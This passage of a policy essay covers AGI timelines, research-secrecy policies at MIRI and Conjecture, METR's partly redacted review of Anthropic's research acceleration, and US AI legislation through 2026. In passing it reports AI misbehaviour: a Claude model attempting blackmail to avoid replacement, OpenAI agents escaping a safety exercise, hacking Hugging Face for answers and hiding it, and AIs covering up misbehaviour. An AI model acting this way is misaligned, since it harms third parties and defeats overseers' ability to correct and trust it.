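Bostrom also described a signalling hazard, in which serious academics avoid a subject that attracts cranks because they fear being mistaken for cranks themselves. That fear may have kept more researchers from discussing AGI's arrival than any written policy did.

### Rules for keeping research private

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) adopted one of the strictest policies on withholding research. MIRI (2018) announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Its researchers were trying to clear up basic confusions about how to aim a powerful AI at a chosen goal, and they could not tell in advance whether an answer would also help people build such an AI.

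Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, said its insights might resemble either interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors, makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and Soares thought MIRI should publish insights of that kind widely. Probability theory alone does not enable a computer to recognise a cat, but it was central to discovering the methods that do. An insight of that kind might speed up AI years later in a way nobody had foreseen.

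Some of his reasons for withholding research had little to do with danger. Explaining half-formed ideas took time, and few outsiders used them. MIRI's researchers also reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, because in public work they avoided ideas they might later regret sharing. Bostrom cites a similar case from central banking, a study of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. It found that members voiced less dissent after detailed transcripts of their meetings began to be published, and that the quality of debate seemed to fall.

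MIRI expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism. In December 2020 it announced that the research programme had largely failed and that it would look for other approaches. Outsiders had seen too little of the work to judge whether criticism would have exposed its problems sooner, or whether any of it would have been dangerous to publish. MIRI later turned to public campaigning, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

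MIRI was open about timelines even in 2018, when Soares wrote that many of his colleagues thought short timelines at least plausible, though they disagreed among themselves. He also thought secrecy about theory mattered less if AGI was near, because a new idea would have little time to change how other people built AGI.

Conjecture, a London company working on AI safety, published a more detailed policy in 2022. It covered only information that could make AI more capable. Staff had to label each project secret, private or public, and keep a written list of everyone who knew about a secret one. Anyone who broke the policy on purpose, including senior managers, would lose their job. The company justified such tight limits by calculating that if each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping its secrets, the chance that all of them do is only 21%.

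Conjecture listed five examples of information that staff should presume dangerous. Three were code, techniques and theories for training AI faster. The other two were attention hazards, because the techniques involved were already public. Staff were not to let outsiders know that Conjecture had used such a technique to speed up training, or was even interested in doing so. This precaution makes sense only if rivals would treat Conjecture's interest as a sign that a technique works.

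Yet in the same public post, Conjecture wrote that AGI was not many years away and that others were already racing towards it. Connor Leahy, who ran the company and oversaw its secrets, later warned on television about extinction and campaigned for limits on AI. Like MIRI, Conjecture saw no contradiction between hiding methods and speaking openly about the danger.

Nobody outside the company can tell whether the policy prevented any harm, because successful secrecy leaves no public evidence and another laboratory may have found the same technique anyway. Written policies are good evidence of what the people who wrote them feared, but measuring a policy's effects would require comparing, for example, how quickly rivals caught up with techniques that one group published and techniques that another withheld.

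Leading AI companies have used similar reasoning. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally did not publish research on making AI more capable, to avoid speeding up progress. Demis Hassabis suggested the same year that the industry might have to stop publishing so openly. Companies with competitors also have a commercial reason to keep their methods secret, so their secrecy is weaker evidence of concern about safety than a nonprofit's.

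### Advice on talking about dates

In September 2020, Ajeya Cotra posted a forecast, *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), on the forum LessWrong. She worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. She asked readers not to share the report widely in a "low-bandwidth way", such as by posting its main graphs on Facebook or Twitter. She said it might contain errors and did not yet represent her employer's official view. She wanted to avoid misleading people, which is a different aim from preventing a race.

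Her estimates became well known anyway. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, drew on them in a public series of essays in 2021. The research group Epoch AI published a guide to the draft report, which was more than 200 pages long. In 2022, Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* restated her original figures, a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050, and moved the median to about 2040. Her request may have helped careful explanations reach readers before the graphs did, but nobody measured whether it did.

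Karnofsky (2023) addressed the fear of a race in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*. He imagined someone trying to convince a friend that AI will soon be very powerful and that building it carelessly is dangerous. The friend will not care about the danger without first believing that AI will be powerful, so the speaker starts there. But the power is easier to understand than the danger, and the friend rushes off to make sure that the right people build AI first.

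Karnofsky wrote that he had seen this happen in several significant cases, which he could not describe. He was especially worried about national security officials because he thought their culture was preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries. He therefore had mixed feelings about spreading the message that powerful AI may be imminent unless speakers made a serious effort to explain the rest. He was also wary of vague warnings about AI, partly because people who did not know why AI is dangerous might relax too soon.

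He wanted people to explain how an AI could harm its own builders and why a system that behaves well in tests might still be unsafe, rather than stay silent. This fits Bostrom's point that when partial information is the danger, the best remedy may be to provide more.

Later events only partly support this advice. Michael Kuiken's 2024 proposal for an American AGI project resembles Karnofsky's story, but Kuiken already knew about the danger, so a fuller explanation might not have changed his mind. The 2023 statement on extinction, a single sentence that did not explain how AI could kill anyone, was the kind of warning Karnofsky distrusted, yet such warnings helped shape the Bletchley summit.

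### The case for openness

Paul Christiano argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that keeping quiet about AI's abilities was more dangerous than discussing them. He urged researchers to publish more about what language models, and particularly agents built from them, could and could not do, even if this attracted some investment.

A company that underestimates its own model may guard it too loosely, or wrongly assume that the model cannot tell a test from real use. Christiano also expected governments to respond mainly to evidence of dangerous abilities. He thought a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress.

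Christiano thought the harm was fairly small, partly because early progress uses up easy improvements. He estimated that bringing AI forward by one day through better agents would slow it by about half a day later on. A day of safety research would probably be at least twice as valuable by then, because researchers would be studying more dangerous systems, so the extra half day would make up for the day lost. But he considered anything from zero to 0.9 days a reasonable estimate of the later slowdown, and if it were zero, the lost day would not be made up.

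Other people may discover what a researcher withholds. According to Christiano, within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020, several people independently discovered that they could get it to reason by having it write out its steps. OpenAI's staff had discussed the idea before they trained the model. MIRI had acknowledged that the longer it delayed a release, the more likely others were to waste time duplicating the work.

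Critics of Christiano's post replied that nobody had a workable plan for what to do once tests revealed dangerous abilities, and they preferred to work on limiting AI before then. Christiano had also assumed that agents were unusually safe because people could read their intermediate steps, and that agents might become as useful as humans before they began seriously gaming their objectives. But in October 2026 the evaluation group METR warned that AIs were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. This weakens his case for welcoming better agents, but it gives people more reason to want to know what agents are doing.

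Secrecy also gives power to those who hold the secrets. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's observation that insiders often owe their influence to classified information and so tend to see publishing it as a threat. An AI company that knows much more than anyone else about its progress has a similar advantage over investors and legislators, because it can tell either group that AGI is near, or that it is not, with little risk of being contradicted.

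If companies keep their progress secret, the public also has less time to prepare. METR argued in January 2025 that testing a model before its public release is not enough, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it. An official who first learns of a new ability on release day could not prepare for it during the months when the company was already using it.

These arguments are strongest for evidence about existing systems. A predicted date for AGI without supporting evidence would not have helped a company in 2023 decide how closely to guard its model, and it would have given outsiders nothing to check.

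### The redacted report on Anthropic

Christiano wrote his post at the request of the team that later became METR. By 2026 METR was working inside the leading AI companies, which had stronger models than the ones they had released. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and examine confidential evidence for its first report on the risks of AI agents acting against their developers. The companies could decide which confidential evidence METR published but could not edit its conclusions.

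METR then spent more than eleven weeks studying how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Its staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data without payment from the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In findings published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty was large, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

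In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published report. Anthropic had the right to remove any confidential information, and said it was removing material "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

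Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since details of how AI speeds up research could help rivals speed up theirs. But the redactions do little to prevent a race that begins because people believe AGI is near, since they leave the most alarming conclusion public and remove much of what a sceptical government or company would need to judge it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the conclusion to a general audience the same day.

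The missing evidence might not have settled the question. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain. The part of the benchmark analysis that appeared in the report was also inconclusive. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers.

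Anthropic's public account was less complete than its private one. In August 2026 it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement was defensible, but it gave readers little indication of how close the estimate was to two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

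METR's access also let it question Anthropic's judgement about risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Public evidence can sometimes fill gaps in what laboratories disclose. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report in May and found that, on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have rejected the company's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. It accepted the conclusion because, since the model's release, METR's own tests had shown limits to the model's abilities and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key area of research.

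### Forecasting from partial evidence

Outside forecasters used METR's estimate despite the redactions. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called METR's report the biggest single reason they moved their forecasts earlier. They qualified its implications with "If they're right", warned that their own hurried modelling might contain errors, and asked readers for corrections. They also used a graph of automation that Anthropic had released, and AI users' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, though they thought those estimates might be too optimistic. Several of these methods gave similar dates, but they are not fully independent, because much of the information came from one company.

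The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regretted the redactions but found the result consistent with public trends and with what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying. (RSI means recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) He acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong. In August, in Don't Worry About the Vase's *Anthropic Risk Report*, he had praised Anthropic for voluntarily disclosing alarming information. His favourable view depended on the company not "silently omitting the worst of it", which he presumed it was not doing.

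METR's access makes that presumption easier to test, but readers must then rely partly on METR instead of Anthropic. METR has a reason not to offend companies because it needs them to grant it access again. Its blunt account of the redactions suggests that this has not stopped it from speaking openly.

State laws now require some disclosures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They may remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can.

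New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and shortens the deadline for reporting critical incidents to 72 hours, according to The Paypers. Illinois will also require independent annual audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. California's law does not require companies to publish how fast their models are improving or when they expect AGI, so Anthropic could legally have refused to let METR publish its estimate.

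## How short-timeline claims have been used in fights over AI laws

SB 53 and the RAISE Act followed several years of argument over how far legislators should act on forecasts. Some researchers and companies told legislators that powerful or dangerous AI might be only a few years away, while White House advisers later told the public that AGI was not imminent. Each side used its forecast to support particular policies.

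### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047. It would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a model to take precautions against catastrophic harm, such as someone using the model to build a weapon that kills many people.

Supporters argued that the danger might be close, but most were vague about when. In a 2024 letter to California's state leadership, Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell called the timing uncertain but saw a real possibility of catastrophic risks "within years, rather than decades". They expected the next generation of models to make the need for the bill more obvious within a year. They also argued that companies that thought the risks were science fiction should not mind taking responsibility for preventing them.

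Anthropic (2024) gave a more specific timeline but supported the bill less strongly. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, the company warned of serious misuse "in as little as 1-3 years", but said only that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It thought rapid progress made regulation urgent but also hard to write, because methods for reducing the risks were changing quickly. It therefore wanted a law requiring companies to write their own safety plans and be honest about them, and thought detailed rules might make sense two or three years later. It was willing to accept a state law because it doubted that Congress would act in time.

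Opponents of SB 1047 mostly attacked the evidence rather than predicting a later date for AGI. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), an industry coalition wrote that "these harms are theoretical" and that nobody had yet used a model of the kind the bill would regulate to cause mass casualties. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener that the bill concentrated on "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored existing harms such as discrimination and deepfakes (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She also objected that it relied on safety standards and tests that nobody had yet developed.

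A short timeline is a reasonable response to the complaint that the harms are theoretical, since waiting for the first catastrophe is a poor plan if it could be two years away. But it doesn't resolve Lofgren's complaint about tests, because it would leave researchers even less time to develop them.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but he wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their abilities. He also objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Wiener replied in a statement from his office that AI companies themselves acknowledged that the risks were "real and rapidly increasing". He added that nobody could enforce the companies' voluntary promises.

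The warnings had persuaded Newsom that California should act early, but he did not sign the bill. A month later, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months. By the time that period ended in April 2026, California and New York had passed laws on the most advanced models, but Congress had not.

### Anthropic's date for the White House

In March 2025, Anthropic responded to a White House request for ideas about AI policy by saying that it expected "powerful AI" as soon as late 2026 or 2027 (Anthropic, 2025). It defined this as systems that could match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, work alone for days or weeks, and use a computer as a person does. That is a higher standard than most definitions of AGI.

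Anthropic did not always state the forecast so cautiously. It also told the White House that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. In a summary on its website, it said it expected such systems "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The AI policy newsletter Transformer quoted that version in *What AI companies want from Trump*. An official could have come away with a much firmer prediction than the one in the full submission.

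The company asked the government to:

- build up its ability to test American and foreign models for national security risks
- tighten controls on chip exports, including the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for sale to China
- help AI companies protect their models from theft, for instance by sharing intelligence and speeding up security clearances
- aim for 50 gigawatts of additional electricity for the AI industry by 2027
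- look for uses of AI wherever federal employees process text, images, audio or video
- collect better data on how AI affects jobs and the economy.

The electricity target depended most directly on the forecast, because Anthropic expected training a single leading model to require about five gigawatts by 2027. The request for wider use of AI in government would have made sense on almost any timeline, and Anthropic stood to gain from it as a supplier. None of the requests would have slowed the company down, and Transformer called the safety measures "nothing particularly stringent". Anthropic thought the government should first learn how to gather evidence of critical risks, and make testing compulsory only if there was such evidence.

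Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave almost the same date that June in *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), delivered to the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party. He said America could win the race to powerful AI but also had to make the technology safe. As an example of the danger, he described an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail a fictional executive who planned to replace it. "We can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China," Clark said of this kind of risk.

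This turned a safety problem into a reason for the United States to lead. But Clark also said that models from every major AI laboratory had behaved similarly in tests, which makes it harder to see why American companies could manage the problem and Chinese ones could not. One Republican member, Neal Dunn, asked about the experiment, and the answer did not reassure him much.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also quoted short timelines from Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis in testimony to a House subcommittee on intellectual property and AI. It argued that because AI was becoming more important, the government should help the companies protect their trade secrets and also monitor what they were building.

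When the White House published its AI plan in July 2025, Anthropic said that many of the recommendations reflected its own. The plan supported faster construction of data centres, more use of AI in government, and stronger safety testing. Anthropic still wanted strict export controls and transparency rules for developers. The overlap does not show that Anthropic's forecast of near-term AGI had persuaded anyone, since the administration already wanted more energy production, and Anthropic had praised it for prioritising this from its first day. Within weeks of the plan's release, two White House advisers were saying that AGI was not imminent, which suggests that the government had other reasons for adopting policies Anthropic supported.

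### The ten-year moratorium on state laws

In May 2025, a budget bill from House Republicans included a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI. This was a form of pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, supported the moratorium in testimony to a House subcommittee (*Adam Thierer Testimony*, 2025). He said that politicians, mostly in the states, had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in under five months, and argued that so many conflicting rules would crush small companies and help China catch up.

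Thierer gave no date for AGI. He compared AI to the early internet, which grew quickly after Congress stopped states from imposing discriminatory taxes on it in 1998. The comparison is most persuasive if people can also correct AI's problems as they appear. A ten-year ban on new state rules is much riskier if AI might surpass most experts within two years.

Amodei made this argument in a *New York Times* article that June. He accepted that the moratorium's supporters had understandable reasons, including competition with China, according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*. But he thought that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years and that "in 10 years, all bets are off." Without a federal plan, he wrote, the moratorium would leave the country with neither state laws nor a national policy.

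Both sides therefore appealed to the speed of AI development. Supporters of the moratorium thought the United States must not be slowed down by 50 sets of rules while China was advancing. OpenAI had made a similar argument to the White House in March, when it asked for relief from state laws and warned that America's lead was shrinking. Amodei thought progress was so fast that nobody could know which laws the states would need.

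The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium. Amodei's article was only one of many attacks on the measure. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* listed his argument alongside others, including that states were already protecting people from harm in schools, workplaces, housing and healthcare. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator who had negotiated a compromise and then abandoned it, said the proposal would let technology companies exploit children, artists and conservatives.

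Some Republicans did object to the length of the moratorium. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a member of the House, said that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. Her argument is close to Amodei's, but it rests on uncertainty rather than a forecast. Fewer senators rejected the idea than the final vote suggests, because some who would have accepted the compromise voted to remove the moratorium once the deal had collapsed.

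### White House advisers declare AGI disproved

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many people who had expected a great leap were disappointed. Two days later David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote, "The Doomer narratives were wrong," in a post that Marginal Revolution reproduced in *David Sacks is correct* (2025). Sacks said that "doomers" had expected the leading model to improve itself and leave its rivals far behind. Instead, he said, the best models performed about equally well, companies kept overtaking each other, and models were becoming more specialised.

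Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports that Sacks called this a "Goldilocks" situation, with five large American companies competing hard. He thought the competition would help America win, though he allowed that things could change. He also wrote that predictions of mass job losses were as overhyped as AGI. His colleague Sriram Krishnan went further and called the idea of imminent AGI effectively disproved.

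None of the prominent dates predicted for AGI had passed. Anthropic had named late 2026 or 2027, and Leopold Aschenbrenner 2027. Sacks's evidence was about whether one company would pull far ahead, not how soon AI would match people. AGI could arrive soon without any company pulling far ahead, since five companies could reach it within a few months of each other.

Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* replied that GPT-5 was exactly on trend in METR's estimate of how long a task AI can complete, which many observers considered the most important measure. The newsletter expressed concern that the disappointing launch would give people like Sacks a false sense of security. It also reported METR's finding that AI agents often wrote working code that programmers could not use without further changes, which supported some scepticism.

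Company heads had made the advisers' case easier. In January, Altman had been very confident about building AGI. By August he was saying that the term was not useful, Goldman (2025) reported in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*. An official who noticed both statements could reasonably wonder whether the first was hype.

Sacks and Krishnan wanted the rest of the world to rely on American chips and AI models. In the same month, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China in return for a share of the revenue, although Anthropic had asked for tighter controls on that chip. Selling the H20, or the stronger chip that Trump approved that December, is easier to defend if AGI is still far off.

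Sacks continued to attack people who warned about AI. In November 2025 he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors, Fortune (2025) reported. In January 2026 he warned that pessimism could make America lose the AI race, according to Fortune (2026).

People who fear that missed dates will discredit warnings can cite this episode, but it also shows that opponents can attack before a predicted date has passed. Sacks attacked the most extreme version of what AI safety advocates believed and used one disappointing product as his evidence. He could have made the same attack on a forecaster who had named no year.

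### State laws that needed no date

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law focuses on disclosure instead of making developers legally responsible for preventing catastrophes. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers.

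In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why Anthropic supported such laws. In 2023 and 2024 the company believed that AI might become extremely dangerous but did not know exactly how, and it feared that detailed rules would miss the real risks. Transparency would give the public evidence that legislators could use later. He says Anthropic helped pass both laws and a similar one in Illinois.

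This was also an answer to Newsom's request for evidence. A legislator who thought AGI was 20 years away could support a reporting law as easily as one who thought it was two years away, because neither had to accept the other's forecast. But evidence takes time to collect, and if AGI is two years away, there may be no time to pass a second law based on what the first one reveals. Amodei concedes that transparency laws "are not enough", and says they "felt like all that was possible" when he supported them.

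Efforts at federal pre-emption continued in late 2025, when Republican leaders tried and failed to add it to the annual defence bill. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Like Thierer, he appealed to competition rather than a date for AGI, arguing that excessive state regulation would keep American companies from winning the race.

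In 2026 Anthropic proposed that Congress pre-empt state AI laws only if federal rules on catastrophic risk were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its own proposal. Even then, it wanted states to keep their power over other uses of AI. A company that expects AGI soon has reason to prefer one strong national law to several slow state ones, so a short timeline can also be an argument for pre-emption, though a much weaker one if nothing replaces the state laws.

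### From forecasts to incidents

By June 2026 Amodei was relying less on forecasts. He thought powerful AI was likely if the current trend lasted "only a year or two longer". That would mean between mid-2027 and mid-2028, slightly later than Anthropic's earlier forecast of late 2026 or 2027. But he now asked for much stronger regulation. He wanted independent experts to test the most advanced models and the government to be able to block dangerous ones, much as aviation authorities can ground unsafe aircraft.

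Amodei said that it had been hard to persuade most policymakers while AI still looked like an ordinary technology, but he thought the risks had since become visible. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at hacking had raised fears for banks and critical infrastructure. Anthropic had said in 2024 that serious misuse could become possible within one to three years, and the model appeared in that period. Amodei is not a neutral judge of his own company's forecasts or products, but he had spent years using short timelines to argue for regulation, and he did not think they had worked very well.

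In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress had passed laws to protect the public from AI. They supported the proposal with AI companies' own forecasts, a use the companies had not intended. The bill's official summary, *Section by Section* (2026), begins with warnings from experts and company heads, including Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

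Anthropic used a short timeline to ask for 50 gigawatts of new electricity, and Sanders later used another of its chief executive's forecasts to try to stop the data centres that would need it. Neither conclusion follows from the forecasts alone. Anthropic also assumed that America should stay ahead, and Sanders assumed that the industry should not expand until workers and the public were protected.

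In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department wrote safety rules. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

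The sponsors relied on recent events more than on predictions. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders's announcement mentioned an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped from a safety exercise, hacked the company to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. Casar pointed out that only four years had passed between the first version of ChatGPT and models that their makers could not properly control. His argument is also about the speed of AI progress, but listeners can check it against past events.

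Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Cappelletti quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking in a personal capacity, who thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Scholz's quoted statement gave no date either.

The bill does not rely on a prediction of when superintelligence will arrive, but it still has to define superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, which would cover much of what other people call AGI. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, objected that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. The objection has some force, since some people already count existing systems as AGI. In November Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI would be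 a priority in the next Congress.

### Companies ask for limits

AI companies had said for some time that they would slow down if others did too. In January 2026 Hassabis said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would also stop, and in February Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. Sen. Bernie Sanders used both remarks in his office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Neither man had endorsed a moratorium that applied only to American data centres. Their shared condition is hard to meet because each company or country needs some assurance that the others will do the same.

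A more specific proposal came on 30 November 2026, when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. They proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the metric.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with other companies, but argued that perplexity was easy to game and missed much of what makes a model capable. He also thought that limiting perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success.

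Each limit in such an agreement would apply whenever a model reached it, so the agreement would not depend on anyone's timeline. The companies would still need to believe that the limits would matter soon enough to be worth negotiating. They also have commercial reasons to want an agreement that stops rivals from overtaking them, so their support is not clear evidence that they fear what they are building.

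### What moved votes

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, after a campaign in which AI was a new issue. According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties talked about job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills, which they blamed on data centres. Voters can worry about all of these without having heard that AGI is near.

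The issues are partly connected to timelines. Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs was a forecast of what AI would do within five years, and some voters may have found it more alarming than a date for AGI. Electricity bills are different because people are already paying them. Amodei sees hostility to data centres largely as an outlet for wider economic fears about AI, though his company needs data centres, which gives him a reason to think electricity is not the real complaint. Data centres have also created unusual alliances. Axios notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, both campaign against them.

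Campaign groups on both sides spent heavily. Leading the Future, which received money from Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. It opposed Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress, but its advertisements attacked him over his former employer's work for the immigration authorities rather than AI. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supported stronger safeguards.

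Transformer's post-election analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), concluded that the industry's groups had done poorly and those favouring safety had done well. But it judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. A group can do well by backing candidates who would have won anyway.

Politicians' choice of arguments, which is some evidence of what they expect to persuade people, suggests that few of them thought a date for AGI would win an election. But their public arguments may not be the reasons for their decisions. Newsom's veto message listed his objections to SB 1047, but he had also heard from AI companies and from members of Congress in his own party. Senators voted on the moratorium as part of a huge budget bill, after negotiations that had little to do with AGI.

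It is also hard to tell whether short-timeline claims affected a decision, because several things usually changed at once. Between Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and his signing of SB 53, AI had improved, the bill had become weaker and some of the industry's objections had gone. Any of these changes, or another year of warnings, could explain his change of mind. Interviews with legislators and their staff might help, although people often give better reasons for a decision afterwards than they had at the time. To isolate the effect of a timeline, a researcher would have to show similar people the same proposal with and without the claim that AGI is near.

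## Survey experiments on AGI's nearness and support for regulation

Two political scientists, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, have come closest to testing whether a short timeline changes which policies people support. In March 2024, they gave American adults different dates for the arrival of AI that could replace many kinds of worker, then asked what the government should do. Nearer dates generally did not make people more worried or more supportive of the proposed policies. But those policies dealt with automation and unemployment, so the experiment did not test whether a short timeline would increase support for safety rules on the most advanced AI.

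### Menon and Zhang's experiment

Menon and Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 people to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to threaten jobs ranging from software engineer and legal clerk to teacher and nurse. Each of these groups saw a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060), while the control group saw none. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, said how worried they were about losing work, and rated several policies.

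The experiment drew on the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant events in general terms and near ones in concrete detail. For example, someone might think of next summer's holiday as a rest, but think about packing and train times the day before they leave. If people think about AI in the same way, those told that it may replace nurses in two years should picture the consequences more vividly than those told it may do so in 2060, and should support government action more strongly.

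According to the abstract of *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (Menon and Zhang, UC Merced, 2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss. Nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three groups that had read a forecast were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences were no different.

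UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. The university also wrote that shorter timelines made people "slightly more anxious". Both statements can be true if the nearer dates produced increases too small to distinguish from chance. Menon and Zhang suggested that 2060 might have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption, but they did not test this. People who read the near dates were also not significantly more alarmed than those who read the distant one. The safest interpretation is that reading about AI taking jobs worried people a little and the date made little difference.

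The experiment could have missed a small effect. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people. A comparison of two groups then had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations, or about eight percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly. The experiment would probably not have detected a change of three points, which could matter a great deal in politics.

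Participants also barely changed their own estimates of when job losses would come, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of hearing a short timeline than of believing one. The effect of hearing it is more relevant to someone deciding whether to make an announcement, since most listeners will be free to ignore it. But a listener who came to believe the timeline, perhaps after hearing it from many people over several months, might respond quite differently.

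The choice of policies is a more serious limit. A person who expects AGI in two years could reasonably think retraining is pointless, because AI might soon do the new job too, and still want the government to test powerful models before companies release them. Menon and Zhang see their results as challenging the assumption that making a technological threat feel more immediate will build support for regulation or safety nets. However, their evidence covers only safety nets and limits on automation, not audits, incident reporting or bans on superintelligence, and the texts described lost jobs rather than lost control of AI.

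### News about a person's own job

An earlier experiment did change some policy preferences. For *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (2023), Golin and Rauh asked 4,284 American workers in spring 2022 how likely they were to lose their job to automation, robots or AI within ten years. The average answer was about 35%. Half the workers then saw the average estimate for their occupation next to their own answer. These estimates came from a 2020 survey of workers, although Golin and Rauh attributed them to expert economists for some participants and to people in similar jobs for others.

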